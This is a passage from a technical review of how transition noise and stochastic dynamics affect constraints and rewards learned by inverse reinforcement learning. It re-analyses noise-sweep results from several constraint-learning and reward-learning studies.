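If the zone comes from the wet road, a vehicle on a dry road will keep 8 m away where 4 m would do. It is safe but slower than necessary. The reverse case is less troublesome than it sounds. An agent that takes the 4 m zone to a wet road and plans for the weaker brakes will start braking 8 m from the wall, because it could not stay out of the zone otherwise. It gets into trouble only if it also plans with the wrong dynamics. (Qadri and colleagues expect excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one. But they also assume that the sluggish system's tube contains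 the other, and from this it follows that the agent only has to avoid its own tube, as it would have to do anyway.)

They suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the three rows of the braking table, this gives the 4 m zone, which is the best of the three, but recovering the wall itself would require a vehicle that can stop instantly.

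Another option is to model the dynamics and subtract the braking distance. Zhang and colleagues fit such a model and analyse how its errors affect the recovered constraint. Their model predicts a single next state and minimizes squared error, so in a random environment it would learn the average outcome. This could mislead the learner. If the brakes slow the vehicle at 2 m/s² on average but the expert plans for 0.4 m/s² less, the expert leaves 5 m to stop while the model predicts 4 m. The learner would then place the wall 1 m too close to the vehicle.

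### Inference that ignores chance

Maximum-entropy methods can produce a similar error in rewards. They select the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations in specified respects. In a deterministic environment, this gives each path a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The learner adjusts the reward until the predicted frequencies match the expert's.

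In a random environment, an action no longer determines the path. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, compare two ways of dealing with this. The older, non-causal way averages e^R over the possible outcomes. The causal way conditions each action only on the states that the agent has seen so far and averages the reward itself. For a single decision, the scores of an action are

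non-causal: ln E[e^R]
causal: E[R]

Over several steps, the causal version works backwards from the end of the episode:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = ln Σ_a e^Q(s, a)

This is ordinary planning with a softened maximum.

Suppose a safe path gives a reward of 1, and a risky path gives 2 or −4 with equal probability. The risky path's average reward is −1, but its non-causal score is ln(0.5e² + 0.5e⁻⁴), or about 1.31, because the exponential gives the good outcome far more weight. The non-causal model therefore predicts that experts take the risky path 58% of the time, as if they could count on the good outcome. Experts who follow the causal formula take it only 12% of the time. To match that 12%, the non-causal learner has to subtract about 2.31 from the risky path's reward, although the true reward needed no correction.

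| Probability of −4 | Average payoff | Non-causal score | Experts who take the path | Penalty the learner adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 73% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.89 | 60% | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.71 | 38% | 1.21 |
| 50% | −1 | 1.31 | 12% | 2.31 |
| 90% | −3.4 | −0.28 | 1% | 3.12 |
| 100% | −4 | −4 | 0.7% | 0 |

The penalty comes from the uncertainty, so it disappears when either outcome is certain. If the payoff has a normal distribution with variance σ², the penalty is exactly σ²/2. If the learned reward is then used in a calm environment where the risky path always yields 2, the penalty of 2.31 makes that path appear to be worth −0.31, and the agent takes the safe path for a payoff of 1.

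The learner also penalizes the wrong things. Making the bad outcome infinitely bad lowers the path's non-causal score only from 1.309 to 1.307, so adjusting the cost of that outcome alone could never explain why experts avoid the path. The learner has to penalize the path itself or the good outcome at its end, both of which were harmless.

Maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories causes a related problem, because the environment's randomness counts towards the total. A coin flip on a route adds ln 2 to its score even if both outcomes have the same reward, which doubles the route's odds under the model. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and notes that maximizing causal entropy instead removes it.

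### Which learners make this mistake

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and non-causal models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. In a noise sweep, therefore, only the run without noise is free of the error that comes from using a non-causal model. As the noise increases, a non-causal learner's objective can become stricter for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

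The inventors of maximum-entropy IRL recognized the problem early. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, describes their first treatment of random dynamics as approximate. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the causal version minimizes the worst-case error in predicting actions, and they say that the non-causal version has no such guarantee. Their helicopter experiment does not measure the size of the bias, because it compares the causal method with a method of a different kind. In constraint learning, McPherson and colleagues observe that the earlier maximum-entropy approach works only for deterministic systems. Later researchers have built several algorithms on causal entropy.

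A method with a non-causal formula can still avoid most of the error in practice. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the causal and non-causal updates for neural networks have nearly the same form, and both compare the expert's runs with the agent's. The error depends on how the agent's runs are generated. If the learner calculates them from the e^R formula, they contain too many gambles. An agent that learns by trial and error in the noisy simulator experiences bad outcomes as often as they really occur, so it will avoid a gamble that loses on average. Constraint learners that train their policies this way, including the network of Anwar and colleagues, should be much less prone to the error than the formula implies.

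Causal entropy doesn't help if the experts themselves treat risk differently from the model. If the risky path gives a reward of 4 or −1 with equal probability, it averages 1.5, but many people would still prefer a certain 1. A causal learner trained on their choices will infer that something about the risky path is bad. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a general problem, because every method needs a model of how behaviour follows from preferences, and no simple model captures this relationship for humans. Such differences can matter more in noisy environments, since attitudes to risk have no effect where outcomes are certain.

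### When different dynamics help

Even with a correct model of behaviour, several rewards can fit the same expert. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), maximum causal entropy provably recovers the true reward up to *potential shaping*. This means that for any function Φ of the state, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

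leads to the same behaviour as r. If a robot earns points for moving closer to its dock and loses them again for moving away, these extra points have no effect on which route is best. But the expectation depends on the transition function. A shaping term that cancels out under one set of dynamics may not cancel under another, and the learned reward may then lead to different behaviour from the true one.

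The same dependence can also narrow down the reward. Suppose an expert decides whether to cross a bridge. Crossing costs an unknown effort k, and reaching the other side is worth an unknown W. On a dry day the expert always gets across, so the log-odds of choosing to cross are W − k. If they are 1, W and k could be 4 and 3, or 10 and 9. On an icy day the expert gets across only half the time, so the log-odds are 0.5W − k. If these are −1, the two equations have a single solution, W = 4 and k = 3. Either day alone gives only one equation, and the change in dynamics provides the second. The learner has to know how slippery the bridge was each time. If the expert simply takes the better option every time, the two days show only that k lies between half of W and W.

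*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) summarizes earlier work that generalizes this idea. For a reward to transfer to any dynamics, the learner has to identify it up to a constant, which is possible with several experts who share a reward but face sufficiently different transition functions. In a grid of 7 × 7 cells with four actions, a reward consists of 196 numbers, and one expert leaves 49 degrees of freedom, one for the value of Φ in each cell. A second expert with a different slip probability reduces these to a single constant, which can be checked by requiring the same change to the reward to be a shaping term under both slip probabilities. A noise sweep with separate demonstrations at each level would therefore give a learner that used all the levels together information that no single level provides. Ordinary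 noise sweeps fit a new objective at each level, so training one objective across many environments comes closer to what the theory requires.

### What a constraint gains and loses in a new environment

Yue and colleagues mainly ask whether a learner should infer a separate constraint or simply add a correction to the known reward. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraint inference by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. However, a learned hard constraint still blocks any action that is a violation in both the old and the new environment, while better rewards elsewhere can outweigh a correction.

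This guarantee is consistent with the tube result because it covers only violations that the two environments have in common. If a noisy training environment has made the forbidden zone too large, the excess lowers reward without reducing safety. Yue and colleagues bound this loss with a second theorem. The bound combines the training error with a term proportional to sin²θ, where the angle θ measures how far apart the two transition functions are. Differences in dynamics therefore weaken the guarantee when the learner has demonstrations from only one environment, although they help to identify a reward when it has demonstrations from both. The theorem also assumes that every permitted state has a minimum probability of being visited, a condition that random transitions may help to meet.

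The grid-world experiments fit the theory but provide little evidence about the effect of noise. The agent took a random action 5% of the time in the original environments and 10% of the time in the new ones, but the reward at the goal also rose, from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15. Policies with a reward correction became unsafe, while those with a learned constraint stayed safe. The larger rewards alone could have produced this difference.

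The safety guarantee applies only to hard constraints, which are difficult to maintain when every action carries some risk. Yue and colleagues write that with a soft constraint, the learned cost again behaves partly like a penalty, and new dynamics can compensate for it. They still expect the learned cost to transfer better than a reward correction, because a change in the rewards alone cannot outweigh it.

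## Constraint learning under increasing noise

Four studies of constraint learning repeated the same training at several noise levels. Two report that a moderate amount of noise helped, and a third reports slightly worse results as noise grew. The fourth treats noise mainly as a cause of constraint violations, but also describes cases in which more noise did no harm. The fourth study and the two that found a benefit share an author, Guiliang Liu, so they are not fully independent. Only one of the four studies measured how far the learned constraint was from the true one at each noise level, while the others measured how agents behaved under the learned constraint.

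### Robots with a forbidden zone

The benchmark of Liu and colleagues contains five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One of them is the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers and moves backwards more easily than forwards. Everything more than 3 units behind its starting point is off limits, so the easiest way to earn reward leads into the forbidden zone. The simulator is normally deterministic. For the noise test, the researchers added a random disturbance η to every new state:

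s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + η

Here f is the simulator's result and η has a normal distribution with mean zero and scale σ. The experiments compared four methods at σ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with five random seeds. BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to separate the agent's behaviour from the expert's. MECL is the maximum-entropy network of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL extends MECL by learning a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. GACL adapts GAIL by adding the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward, so any action that looks forbidden brings a very large penalty.

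Liu and colleagues conclude that the methods generally tolerate noise up to about 0.1. They call it "intriguing" that MECL and BC2L can even benefit from a suitable amount, which they explain in a single clause by saying that the noise leads to stricter constraint functions and so to fewer violations. They published the results as training curves without a table, so it is difficult to tell how large the benefit was.

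In the half-cheetah task, the two methods that benefited from noise, BC2L and MECL, broke the constraint in 47% and 40% of test runs without it. GACL and VICRL never broke the constraint without noise, so noise could not have lowered their rates. This task therefore can't show whether the benefit is specific to BC2L and MECL.

It is also unclear how much the results vary by chance. The tables for the noise-free runs list violation rates of 0.47 and 0.40, both with ±0.24. This is almost exactly p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, and most of the other ± values for violation rates are close to the same formula. They probably describe the spread of single runs, but judging whether a dip in a curve is real requires the spread between seeds.

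The threshold near 0.1 is easier to understand. If the noise also acts on the robot's position, as the formula implies, the disturbances add up from step to step, and a robot that makes no correction will drift as follows.

| Robot | Steps per episode | Distance to the forbidden zone | Typical drift at σ = 0.01 | Typical drift at σ = 0.1 | Chance of drifting in at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
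| Half-cheetah | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 33% |
| Ant | 500 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 17% |
| Swimmer | 500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 80% |

At σ = 0.01, the half-cheetah and the ant almost never enter the forbidden zone, and the swimmer does so in about 2% of episodes. At σ = 0.1, noise alone can cause violations, however good the learned objective is. The benchmark's pendulum task is even more sensitive because its reward is highest to the left of −0.01 and its forbidden zone starts at −0.015. The best permitted strip is therefore 0.005 wide, and a typical disturbance at σ = 0.1 is twenty times that width.

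### Where the strictness could come from

Liu and colleagues did not test their explanation, and a constraint can become stricter in several ways. For example, the experts may have become more cautious. If they worked in the noisy simulator, they had to stay farther from the line, and the learner would infer a larger backward reachable tube. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recorded new demonstrations for each noise level.

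The benchmark collects demonstrations by running a trained expert and keeping only the runs without a violation, which could add to this effect. In a noisy simulator, an expert that turns back 2.9 units from the start would often end up across the line, and those runs would drop out of the data set. Runs that stayed well clear of the line would be overrepresented in what remains, so the forbidden zone would look larger than it would from all of the expert's runs.

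Strictness could also come from the way the benchmark defines the cost of a whole trajectory. The network gives each step a probability φ of being allowed, and the cost is

c(τ) = 1 − φ(s₀, a₀) × φ(s₁, a₁) × φ(s₂, a₂) × …

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticize this formula as very strict, because a single step outside the demonstrated behaviour can bring the cost close to 1 and make the agent overly conservative. They don't discuss noise, but the product is very sensitive to small changes that affect every step. The cost of a 1,000-step trajectory is about 0.10 if φ is 0.9999 at every step, 0.63 if φ is 0.999, and practically 1 if φ is 0.99. Noise that regularly takes a robot slightly outside the demonstrated states could therefore lower φ enough to make almost any long trajectory look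 forbidden. The agent would then break the true constraint less often, even though the network had learned nothing new about where that constraint lies.

### Errors by the expert have the opposite effect

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues made the expert take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. This time, as that share grew, the trained agents violated the constraint more often and earned less reward. GACL and BC2L declined most. MECL was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%.

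BC2L thus improved with one kind of randomness and was particularly vulnerable to another. Both can happen because training compares the agent with the expert. The learned cost of touching the rug rises when the robot slides onto it and falls when a person in the recordings clips it. Transition noise affects only the agent's side of this comparison as long as the demonstrations contain no violations, which the benchmark ensures by discarding runs that violate the constraint. Researchers who train on recordings of real people usually can't do this, because they don't know the true constraint.

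### A more accurate constraint with worse behaviour

Gaurav and colleagues measured the constraint itself. They ran their method in a 7 × 7 grid where the agent can step in eight directions. They tested slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with 50 demonstrations and five seeds for each.

The constraint error covers all 49 cells, including those that neither the expert nor the agent visited. The third column below converts this error into the number of completely wrong cells that would produce it. A second measure, a Wasserstein distance, compares how often the expert and the trained agent visit each cell. It is roughly the average distance the agent's visits would have to move to match the expert's.

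| Slip probability | Constraint error | Equivalent in wrong cells | Mismatch with the expert's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.36 ± 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.13 ± 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 3.9 | 1.29 ± 0.20 |

The drop in error from 0.08 to 0.02 is much larger than the spread between seeds. In the same grid without slips, the network of Anwar and colleagues had an error of 0.11, so adding a slip probability of 0.1 reduced the error twice as much as switching from that network to the newer method. This is the best evidence in constraint learning that noise can improve a learned objective.

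The agent's behaviour did not improve with the learned constraint. Its mismatch with the expert's behaviour rose at every noise level, although the first increase is within the spread between seeds. At a slip probability of 0.3, the constraint's error was less than half that in the deterministic grid, but the agent's behaviour was three times as far from the expert's. Anyone measuring only behaviour would have missed the improvement in the constraint and concluded that noise was purely harmful.

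The two measures can diverge because behaviour also depends on how well the agent learns to act under the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues observed that their constrained reinforcement learning performed worse in more random environments, so an agent there may learn the constraint almost perfectly and still act poorly. In the deterministic grid, an agent can copy the expert's route closely even if its learned constraint is wrong in cells off the route.

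They attribute the lower error to coverage. With a few slips, the agent visits more states, and the algorithm learns to avoid more of them. With many slips, they say, the demonstrations become noisy too, and the learned constraint gets worse again. So the expert also slipped in this experiment, not just the agent.

The way they selected demonstrations fits this account. A visit to a forbidden cell costs 1, and they required only that the average cost per demonstration be at most 0.99, so the demonstrations could average almost one forbidden visit each. On a ten-step route, an expert slips once on average at a slip probability of 0.1 and five times at 0.5, so at the highest noise level the demonstrations could easily contain violations. These would lower the learned cost of forbidden cells, as the random expert actions did in the robot benchmark. If this is right, the curve combines a benefit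 from the agent's slips with a growing harm from the expert's.

Part of the improvement may simply come from longer training. Training stops when the mismatch with the expert falls below a preset tolerance, or after ten rounds at most. Slips increase the mismatch, so the runs in slippery grids may have gone through more rounds of constraint updates. The extra rounds probably don't account for the whole improvement, since the mismatch was only slightly higher at 0.1 than at 0, but a fixed number of rounds would have ruled out this explanation.

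The sweep covers one method in one small grid. Gaurav and colleagues also used a second grid, where their method had an error of only 0.04 without slips, and it would be useful to know whether noise helps there too. They tested no slip probabilities between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.3, so the best value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

### A method with little to gain

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports less favourable results from a sweep of noise levels, also in a grid world. The agent must travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal around forbidden cells. It loses a point for every step, gains one for reaching the goal, and has at most 200 steps. As the probability of a random move increased, the new method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraint slightly more often, on average over five seeds. Noise did not help at any level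 in the sweep.

Their violation rate is the share of time steps with a violation, whereas the benchmark's is the share of episodes with one. They end each evaluation episode at the first violation, so a violation at step 10 counts as 10% and one at step 50 as 2%, although the agent broke the constraint once in each case. Their rates are therefore hard to compare with those of the other studies, and noise that merely delayed a violation would look like an improvement.

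Two older methods, the network of Anwar and colleagues and VICRL, failed as the randomness grew. The researchers attribute this to non-causal entropy, which may be part of the reason. But both methods train their agents by trial and error, which should prevent most of the error that non-causal entropy causes. The new method also differs from them in other ways. For example, it first trains part of its cost network to compress and reconstruct states. When the researchers left out this step in the robot tasks, the share of time steps in which the swimmer violated a constraint rose from 0.2% to 22%. The grid-world comparison doesn't separate the effect of such differences from the effect of causal entropy.

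Another experiment in the same study, also relevant to regularization, varied the randomness of the policy. The agent receives a bonus, weighted by β, for acting unpredictably. The researchers tried four values of β in the deterministic robot tasks, with ten seeds each.

| Entropy weight β | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: violations | Pendulum: violations | Half-cheetah: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
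| 0.00001 | 177 | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 257 | 0.2% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 253 | 12% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 192 | 11% | 17% | 2.4% |

In the swimmer and pendulum tasks, an intermediate weight gave the fewest violations. For the swimmer, the differences are much larger than the standard errors, which are 9 percentage points at the lowest weight and 0.1 at the next. The researchers suggest that agents with too little randomness may overfit the expert's trajectories. They did not measure overfitting, but slips produced the same pattern in Gaurav and colleagues' grid, even though the environment here contained no noise.

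The method may not have benefited from noise in the grid world because a random policy already provided variety, leaving less for a slippery floor to add. The results don't support this explanation, since the researchers used the smallest of the four weights there, 0.00001. They don't rule it out either, because the right weight depends on the size of the rewards.

### Noise as a cause of violations

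In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) treat random transitions as a problem for constraint learners to solve. They argue that human experts tend to avoid risk, so an agent that considers only average costs cannot reproduce their behaviour. Their method, UAICRL, estimates the whole distribution of future costs and limits the average of the worst cases. It also generates additional trajectories that resemble the recorded ones, so that the constraint network has to extrapolate less.

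A route with a cost of 1 in 2% of cases and 0 otherwise has an average cost of 0.02. The average over the worst quarter of cases is 0.08, four times as much. An agent that limits this second number will keep further away from danger, even if the learned cost of each step stays the same.

Xu and Liu tested this part of the method separately by giving agents the true constraint, so the differences between agents came from the policy, not from constraint learning. In the noisy half-cheetah task, agents that limited the worst cases still collected reward and mostly violated the constraint less often than agents that limited the average, though they were sometimes too cautious to earn much. In a grid world, an ordinary agent at a critical cell moved left, close to the forbidden cells, while an agent with the distribution estimate moved diagonally away from them.

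For the full task of learning a constraint, they used the same robots and the same three values of σ as in the benchmark. They give exact scores for σ = 0.1. The table compares these with the benchmark's noise-free results, showing the violation rate without noise before the arrow and the rate at σ = 0.1 after it.

| Robot | BC2L | MECL | GACL | VICRL | UAICRL (σ = 0.1 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
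| Half-cheetah | 47% → 69% | 40% → 67% | 0% → 29% | 0% → 57% | 7% |
| Ant | 0% → 31% | 0% → 52% | 0% → 29% | 2% → 37% | 42% |
| Walker | 0% → 0% | 19% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 84% → 89% | 88% → 90% | 42% → 92% | 59% → 88% | 86% |
| Pendulum | 58% → 91% | 73% → 93% | 100% → 87% | 39% → 91% | 52% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, and Xu and Liu used four seeds instead of five. But 15 of the 20 violation rates went up and only three went down, which agrees with the benchmark's finding that σ = 0.1 is too much noise. In the swimmer task, all five methods had violation rates between 86% and 92%, not far from the 80% that drift alone would produce. Xu and Liu note that even agents that know the true constraint struggle there. In the half-cheetah task, UAICRL avoided most violations despite noise of this size. It violated the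 constraint in 7% of runs and earned a reward of 1,714, while the other methods earned between 333 and 615.

Two of the three decreases are in the walker task, where an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. Noise probably makes the robot fall sooner, before it can reach a line 3 units away. Earlier falls may not fully explain the decreases, since MECL earned a reward of 167 with noise and 127 without.

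Xu and Liu also ran experiments in three grid worlds where the environment occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one. The table shows the violation rates at replacement probabilities of 0.001 (before the arrow) and 0.01 (after it).

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC2L | 29% → 33% | 27% → 19% | 52% → 58% |
| MECL | 36% → 53% | 27% → 33% | 73% → 63% |
| GACL | 67% → 43% | 11% → 29% | 84% → 78% |
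| VICRL | 19% → 35% | 28% → 33% | 53% → 45% |
| UAICRL | 9% → 13% | 7% → 9% | 38% → 34% |

More noise reduced the rate in six of the 15 cases and increased it in nine, and the average rose only from 37% to 39%. The two methods that had benefited from noise in the robot benchmark did worse in two of the three grids. But these noise levels are very low. On a ten-step route, a random action occurs in about 1% of episodes at the lower level and 10% at the higher. At the smallest slip probability that Gaurav and colleagues tested, at least one slip occurs in 65% of such episodes. The grids therefore provide little evidence against a benefit at moderate levels.

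Xu and Liu remark that larger noise does not necessarily worsen performance. They explain that small noise barely shows up in the agent's estimate of the distribution of future costs, while larger noise makes the spread of possible costs visible, so the method responds more strongly to the risk. They describe the result as a stricter constraint function, in almost the same words as the earlier benchmark. However, their explanation can't account for the benefit for MECL and BC2L in the benchmark, because those methods don't estimate this distribution.

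It also fits only some of the robots. Xu and Liu limited the average of the worst 25% of cases for the half-cheetah and the pendulum. For the ant, the walker and the swimmer, they set the level to 0.95, which by their definition means the worst 95% of cases. Averaging over those cases gives nearly the ordinary average, and in the example with the 2% risk it raises the cost only from 0.020 to 0.021.

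The robot results are easier to interpret if we know how the experts were trained. The code for *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published on GitHub by Jasonxu1225, includes a recipe that first trains an expert at a chosen noise level and then records its demonstrations. Experts trained this way would have learned to keep a distance that suits the noise. This code builds on the benchmark's, so Liu and colleagues may have trained their experts the same way, but the shared code doesn't confirm it.

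The generated trajectories had the opposite effect. In the grid worlds, the constraint maps from the network of Anwar and colleagues forbade some cells unnecessarily. Xu and Liu report that UAICRL avoided many of these errors because its generated trajectories included routes that were missing from the demonstrations. More variety in the expert's data can thus make a constraint both less strict and more accurate.

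### Early overfitting remains an inference

Noise may prevent the constraint network from overfitting in the first rounds of training. The theory makes this inference plausible, but none of the four studies measured the error on held-out data while training under noise, and a score at the end of training can't show when or why a constraint went wrong.

Some of the reported observations count against the idea that noise acts as a regularizer. Gaurav and colleagues, who found the clearest improvement, write that their method "doesn't seem to suffer from any overfitting issues". They tracked the constraint error from round to round only in environments without slips.

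At σ = 0.001 and 0.01, GACL worked well for the ant and poorly for the other robots. Xu and Liu think the poor results arose because GACL's discriminator overfits imperfect data early in training and then penalizes large permitted areas so heavily that the agent stops learning. If they are right, noise at these two levels did not prevent early overfitting. However, they support this diagnosis only with the agents' scores. They also argue that the ant's discriminator is less likely to overfit because the ant has 113 state variables, far more than the other robots. This is surprising because a classifier with more inputs and the same amount of data can usually separate two groups by accident more easily. Xu and Liu also say in the same discussion that a data set of fixed size covers less of a high-dimensional space.

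All four studies also kept the number of demonstrations fixed while varying the noise. Repeating the grid-world sweep with 10, 50 and 250 demonstrations would show whether the best noise level falls with more data, as smoothing predicts. Researchers would have to measure the constraint error as well as the behaviour, because a policy that plans for slips could produce the same shift.

A direct test of early overfitting would train on 40 of the 50 demonstrations and compare the network's average cost for those 40 with its average cost for the other ten after every round. If noise prevents early overfitting, the gap should open quickly in the deterministic runs and stay small in the noisy ones. If the benefit comes from coverage, the gap may be the same in both, and the constraint error should fall mainly in cells that only the noisy agents reach. To rule out the experts' caution as a cause,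 all runs would have to use the same demonstrations, recorded without noise.

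## Rewards learned from demonstrations: noisy dynamics and noise added on purpose

Unlike constraint learners, most methods that learn from demonstrations have to infer the whole reward. Some researchers ran these methods in random environments and measured how much reward the agent earned. Others added noise only to the data used to fit the reward, which makes the noise's effect much easier to isolate.

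### Returns fall while ratios rise

In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their variant of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on the inverted pendulum at a range of noise levels. In this task, a cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps and earns a point for each. AIRL resembles GAIL, but its discriminator contains an explicit reward function that researchers can keep after training. At each noise level, the learner received 100 trajectories from an expert acting under the same noise.

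| Standard deviation of the noise | Expert's return | Learner's return | Learner's share of the expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 802 | 1,000 | 125% |
| 0.6 | 582 | 906 | 156% |
| 0.65 | 438 | 710 | 162% |
| 0.7 | 271 | 473 | 175% |

Training also became less stable as the noise increased. Nobody measured the learned reward itself, so it isn't safe to conclude from the returns that noise above 0.5 only does harm, or from the last column that the learned reward kept improving with more noise.

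Part of the learner's lead probably comes from how the scores were chosen. Zhan and colleagues tested it every 1,000 steps over 100,000 training steps and reported its best performance. When scores vary this much, the best of a hundred tests will be well above the average.

A learner can also balance a pole for a long time without learning a good reward. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested three GAIL implementations on *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning. Two of them prolonged episodes whether or not this was desirable, matching the expert in a task where lasting longer was better and doing worse than random actions in one where stopping was best. The pendulum task rewards only lasting longer. The reward formula that Zhan and colleagues use can be positive or negative, so it doesn't automatically create this bias, but their results can't rule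 it out.

The sweep also starts too high to show a benefit from moderate noise. In separate experiments, the learner reached the maximum of 1,000 both without noise and at a noise level of 0.5. Those experiments also included four harder tasks, each with 1,000 expert trajectories. The table shows the results without noise before the arrow and at 0.5 after it.

| Task | Expert's return | AIRL's share | Share for the method of Zhan and colleagues |
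|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 9,357 → 140 | 4% → 107% | 100% → 130% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,263 → 1,516 | 104% → 181% | 107% → 189% |
| Half-cheetah | 13,499 → 1,114 | 24% → 64% | 48% → 104% |
| Walker | 4,521 → 3,269 | 80% → 93% | 97% → 107% |

Zhan and colleagues also tested GAIL and a more data-efficient relative of it. Across the four methods and four tasks, noise lowered all 16 returns, but 14 of the 16 rose as a share of the expert's return, most likely because the experts lost even more than the learners. A half-cheetah that earns 13,499 has a fast and precise gait that is hard to copy. Noise makes that gait impossible, and the clumsier one that remains is easier to copy. A rising share of the expert's return is therefore poor evidence that noise has improved a reward.

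### Learned without noise, used with noise

One way to separate the reward from the policy is to learn the reward under one noise level and use it under another. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this on six tasks, ranging from a pendulum to a racing game played from raw images. They learned a cost function without noise and then trained a new policy on it at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5. The noise is a random error added to the agent's commands, and everything else in the environment is deterministic.

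Xu and colleagues conclude that noise made every method perform worse. With their own method, RHIRL, the hopper achieved 95% of the noise-free expert's return without noise and 67% at the higher noise level. With f-IRL, an earlier method that performed about as well without noise, the walker's share fell from 99% to 22%. GAIL produces no reusable cost function, so Xu and colleagues ran its old policy in the noisy environment, where the hopper's share fell from 82% to 6%.

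RHIRL's pendulum was an exception, staying at about 106% throughout. So was AIRL's walker, which scored 0% without noise, 28% at the lower noise level and 36% at the higher one. Its cost function was the same in all three cases, so the improvement can't have come from a better objective. It may have come from retraining rather than from the noise. Xu and colleagues trained new policies for the two noisy cases, but the noise-free score apparently belongs to the policy from the original training. They didn't train a new policy without noise for comparison.

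In the other cases, the task itself gets harder, so much of the loss also has little to do with the cost function. At the higher noise level, the walker's expert earned 3,624 instead of 4,999. A new policy trained on RHIRL's noise-free cost earned 3,440, or 95% of what the expert earned under the same conditions.

Xu and colleagues also learned costs in the noisy environments, using demonstrations from those environments. Their appendix lists the returns, so we can compare the two kinds of cost under the same noise. In the RHIRL results below, the return before the slash is for the cost learned without noise, and the return after it is for the cost learned with noise.

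| Task | Return at noise level 0.2 | Return at noise level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −125 / −122 | −126 / −132 |
| Lunar lander | 206 / 234 | 176 / 198 |
| Hopper | 2,577 / 3,122 | 2,152 / 2,776 |
| Walker | 4,039 / 4,473 | 3,440 / 3,447 |
| Ant | 3,193 / 2,373 | 867 / 231 |
| Racing | 262 / 206 | 110 / 54 |

Across RHIRL, f-IRL and AIRL, the costs learned with noise did better in 14 of 18 cases at the lower noise level and in 10 of 18 at the higher one. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The counts seem to fit the familiar pattern in which moderate noise helps more than strong noise, but there are two simpler explanations.

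The first is practice, because a cost learned at noise level 0.2 comes from an expert who had learned to act at 0.2, and Xu and colleagues tested it at the same level. They point out that a cost learned from perfect demonstrations contains no information about the long-term consequences of an action under strong noise. The quality of the demonstrations matters too. In the ant task, the expert's return fell from 5,759 to 253 at the higher noise level. An agent using the cost learned from the good, noise-free demonstrations had a return of 867 at that level, more than three times the expert's.

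A test for regularization would instead involve learning the cost with noise and then training a new policy without it. If the noise had smoothed away accidental features of the cost, that policy should do at least as well as one whose cost was learned without noise, even though it hasn't practiced with noise. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues ran this experiment.

### A middle level of distraction

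A learner can also do badly in a random environment because it misinterprets luck. Freire and colleagues built a task called RiskyPath to detect this error in methods based on non-causal maximum entropy. The agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state worth −100. Counting only these final rewards, the non-causal formula predicts that a third of experts will take the shortcut, although it is worth −49.5 on average. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that such a learner would even prefer the shortcut if it discounts later rewards heavily enough, because the shortcut can reach the goal sooner. The methods of Zhan and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues train or plan with simulated outcomes, so this error is unlikely to explain much of their results.

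Another task in DERAIL produced a peak at a moderate level of noise. The agent starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 grid and earns reward for staying in the centre. It observes its two coordinates and L meaningless random numbers. The method fits a reward function to repeated comparisons between two of the agent's runs, instead of to demonstrations. The true reward determined which run was better, so the comparisons contained no errors.

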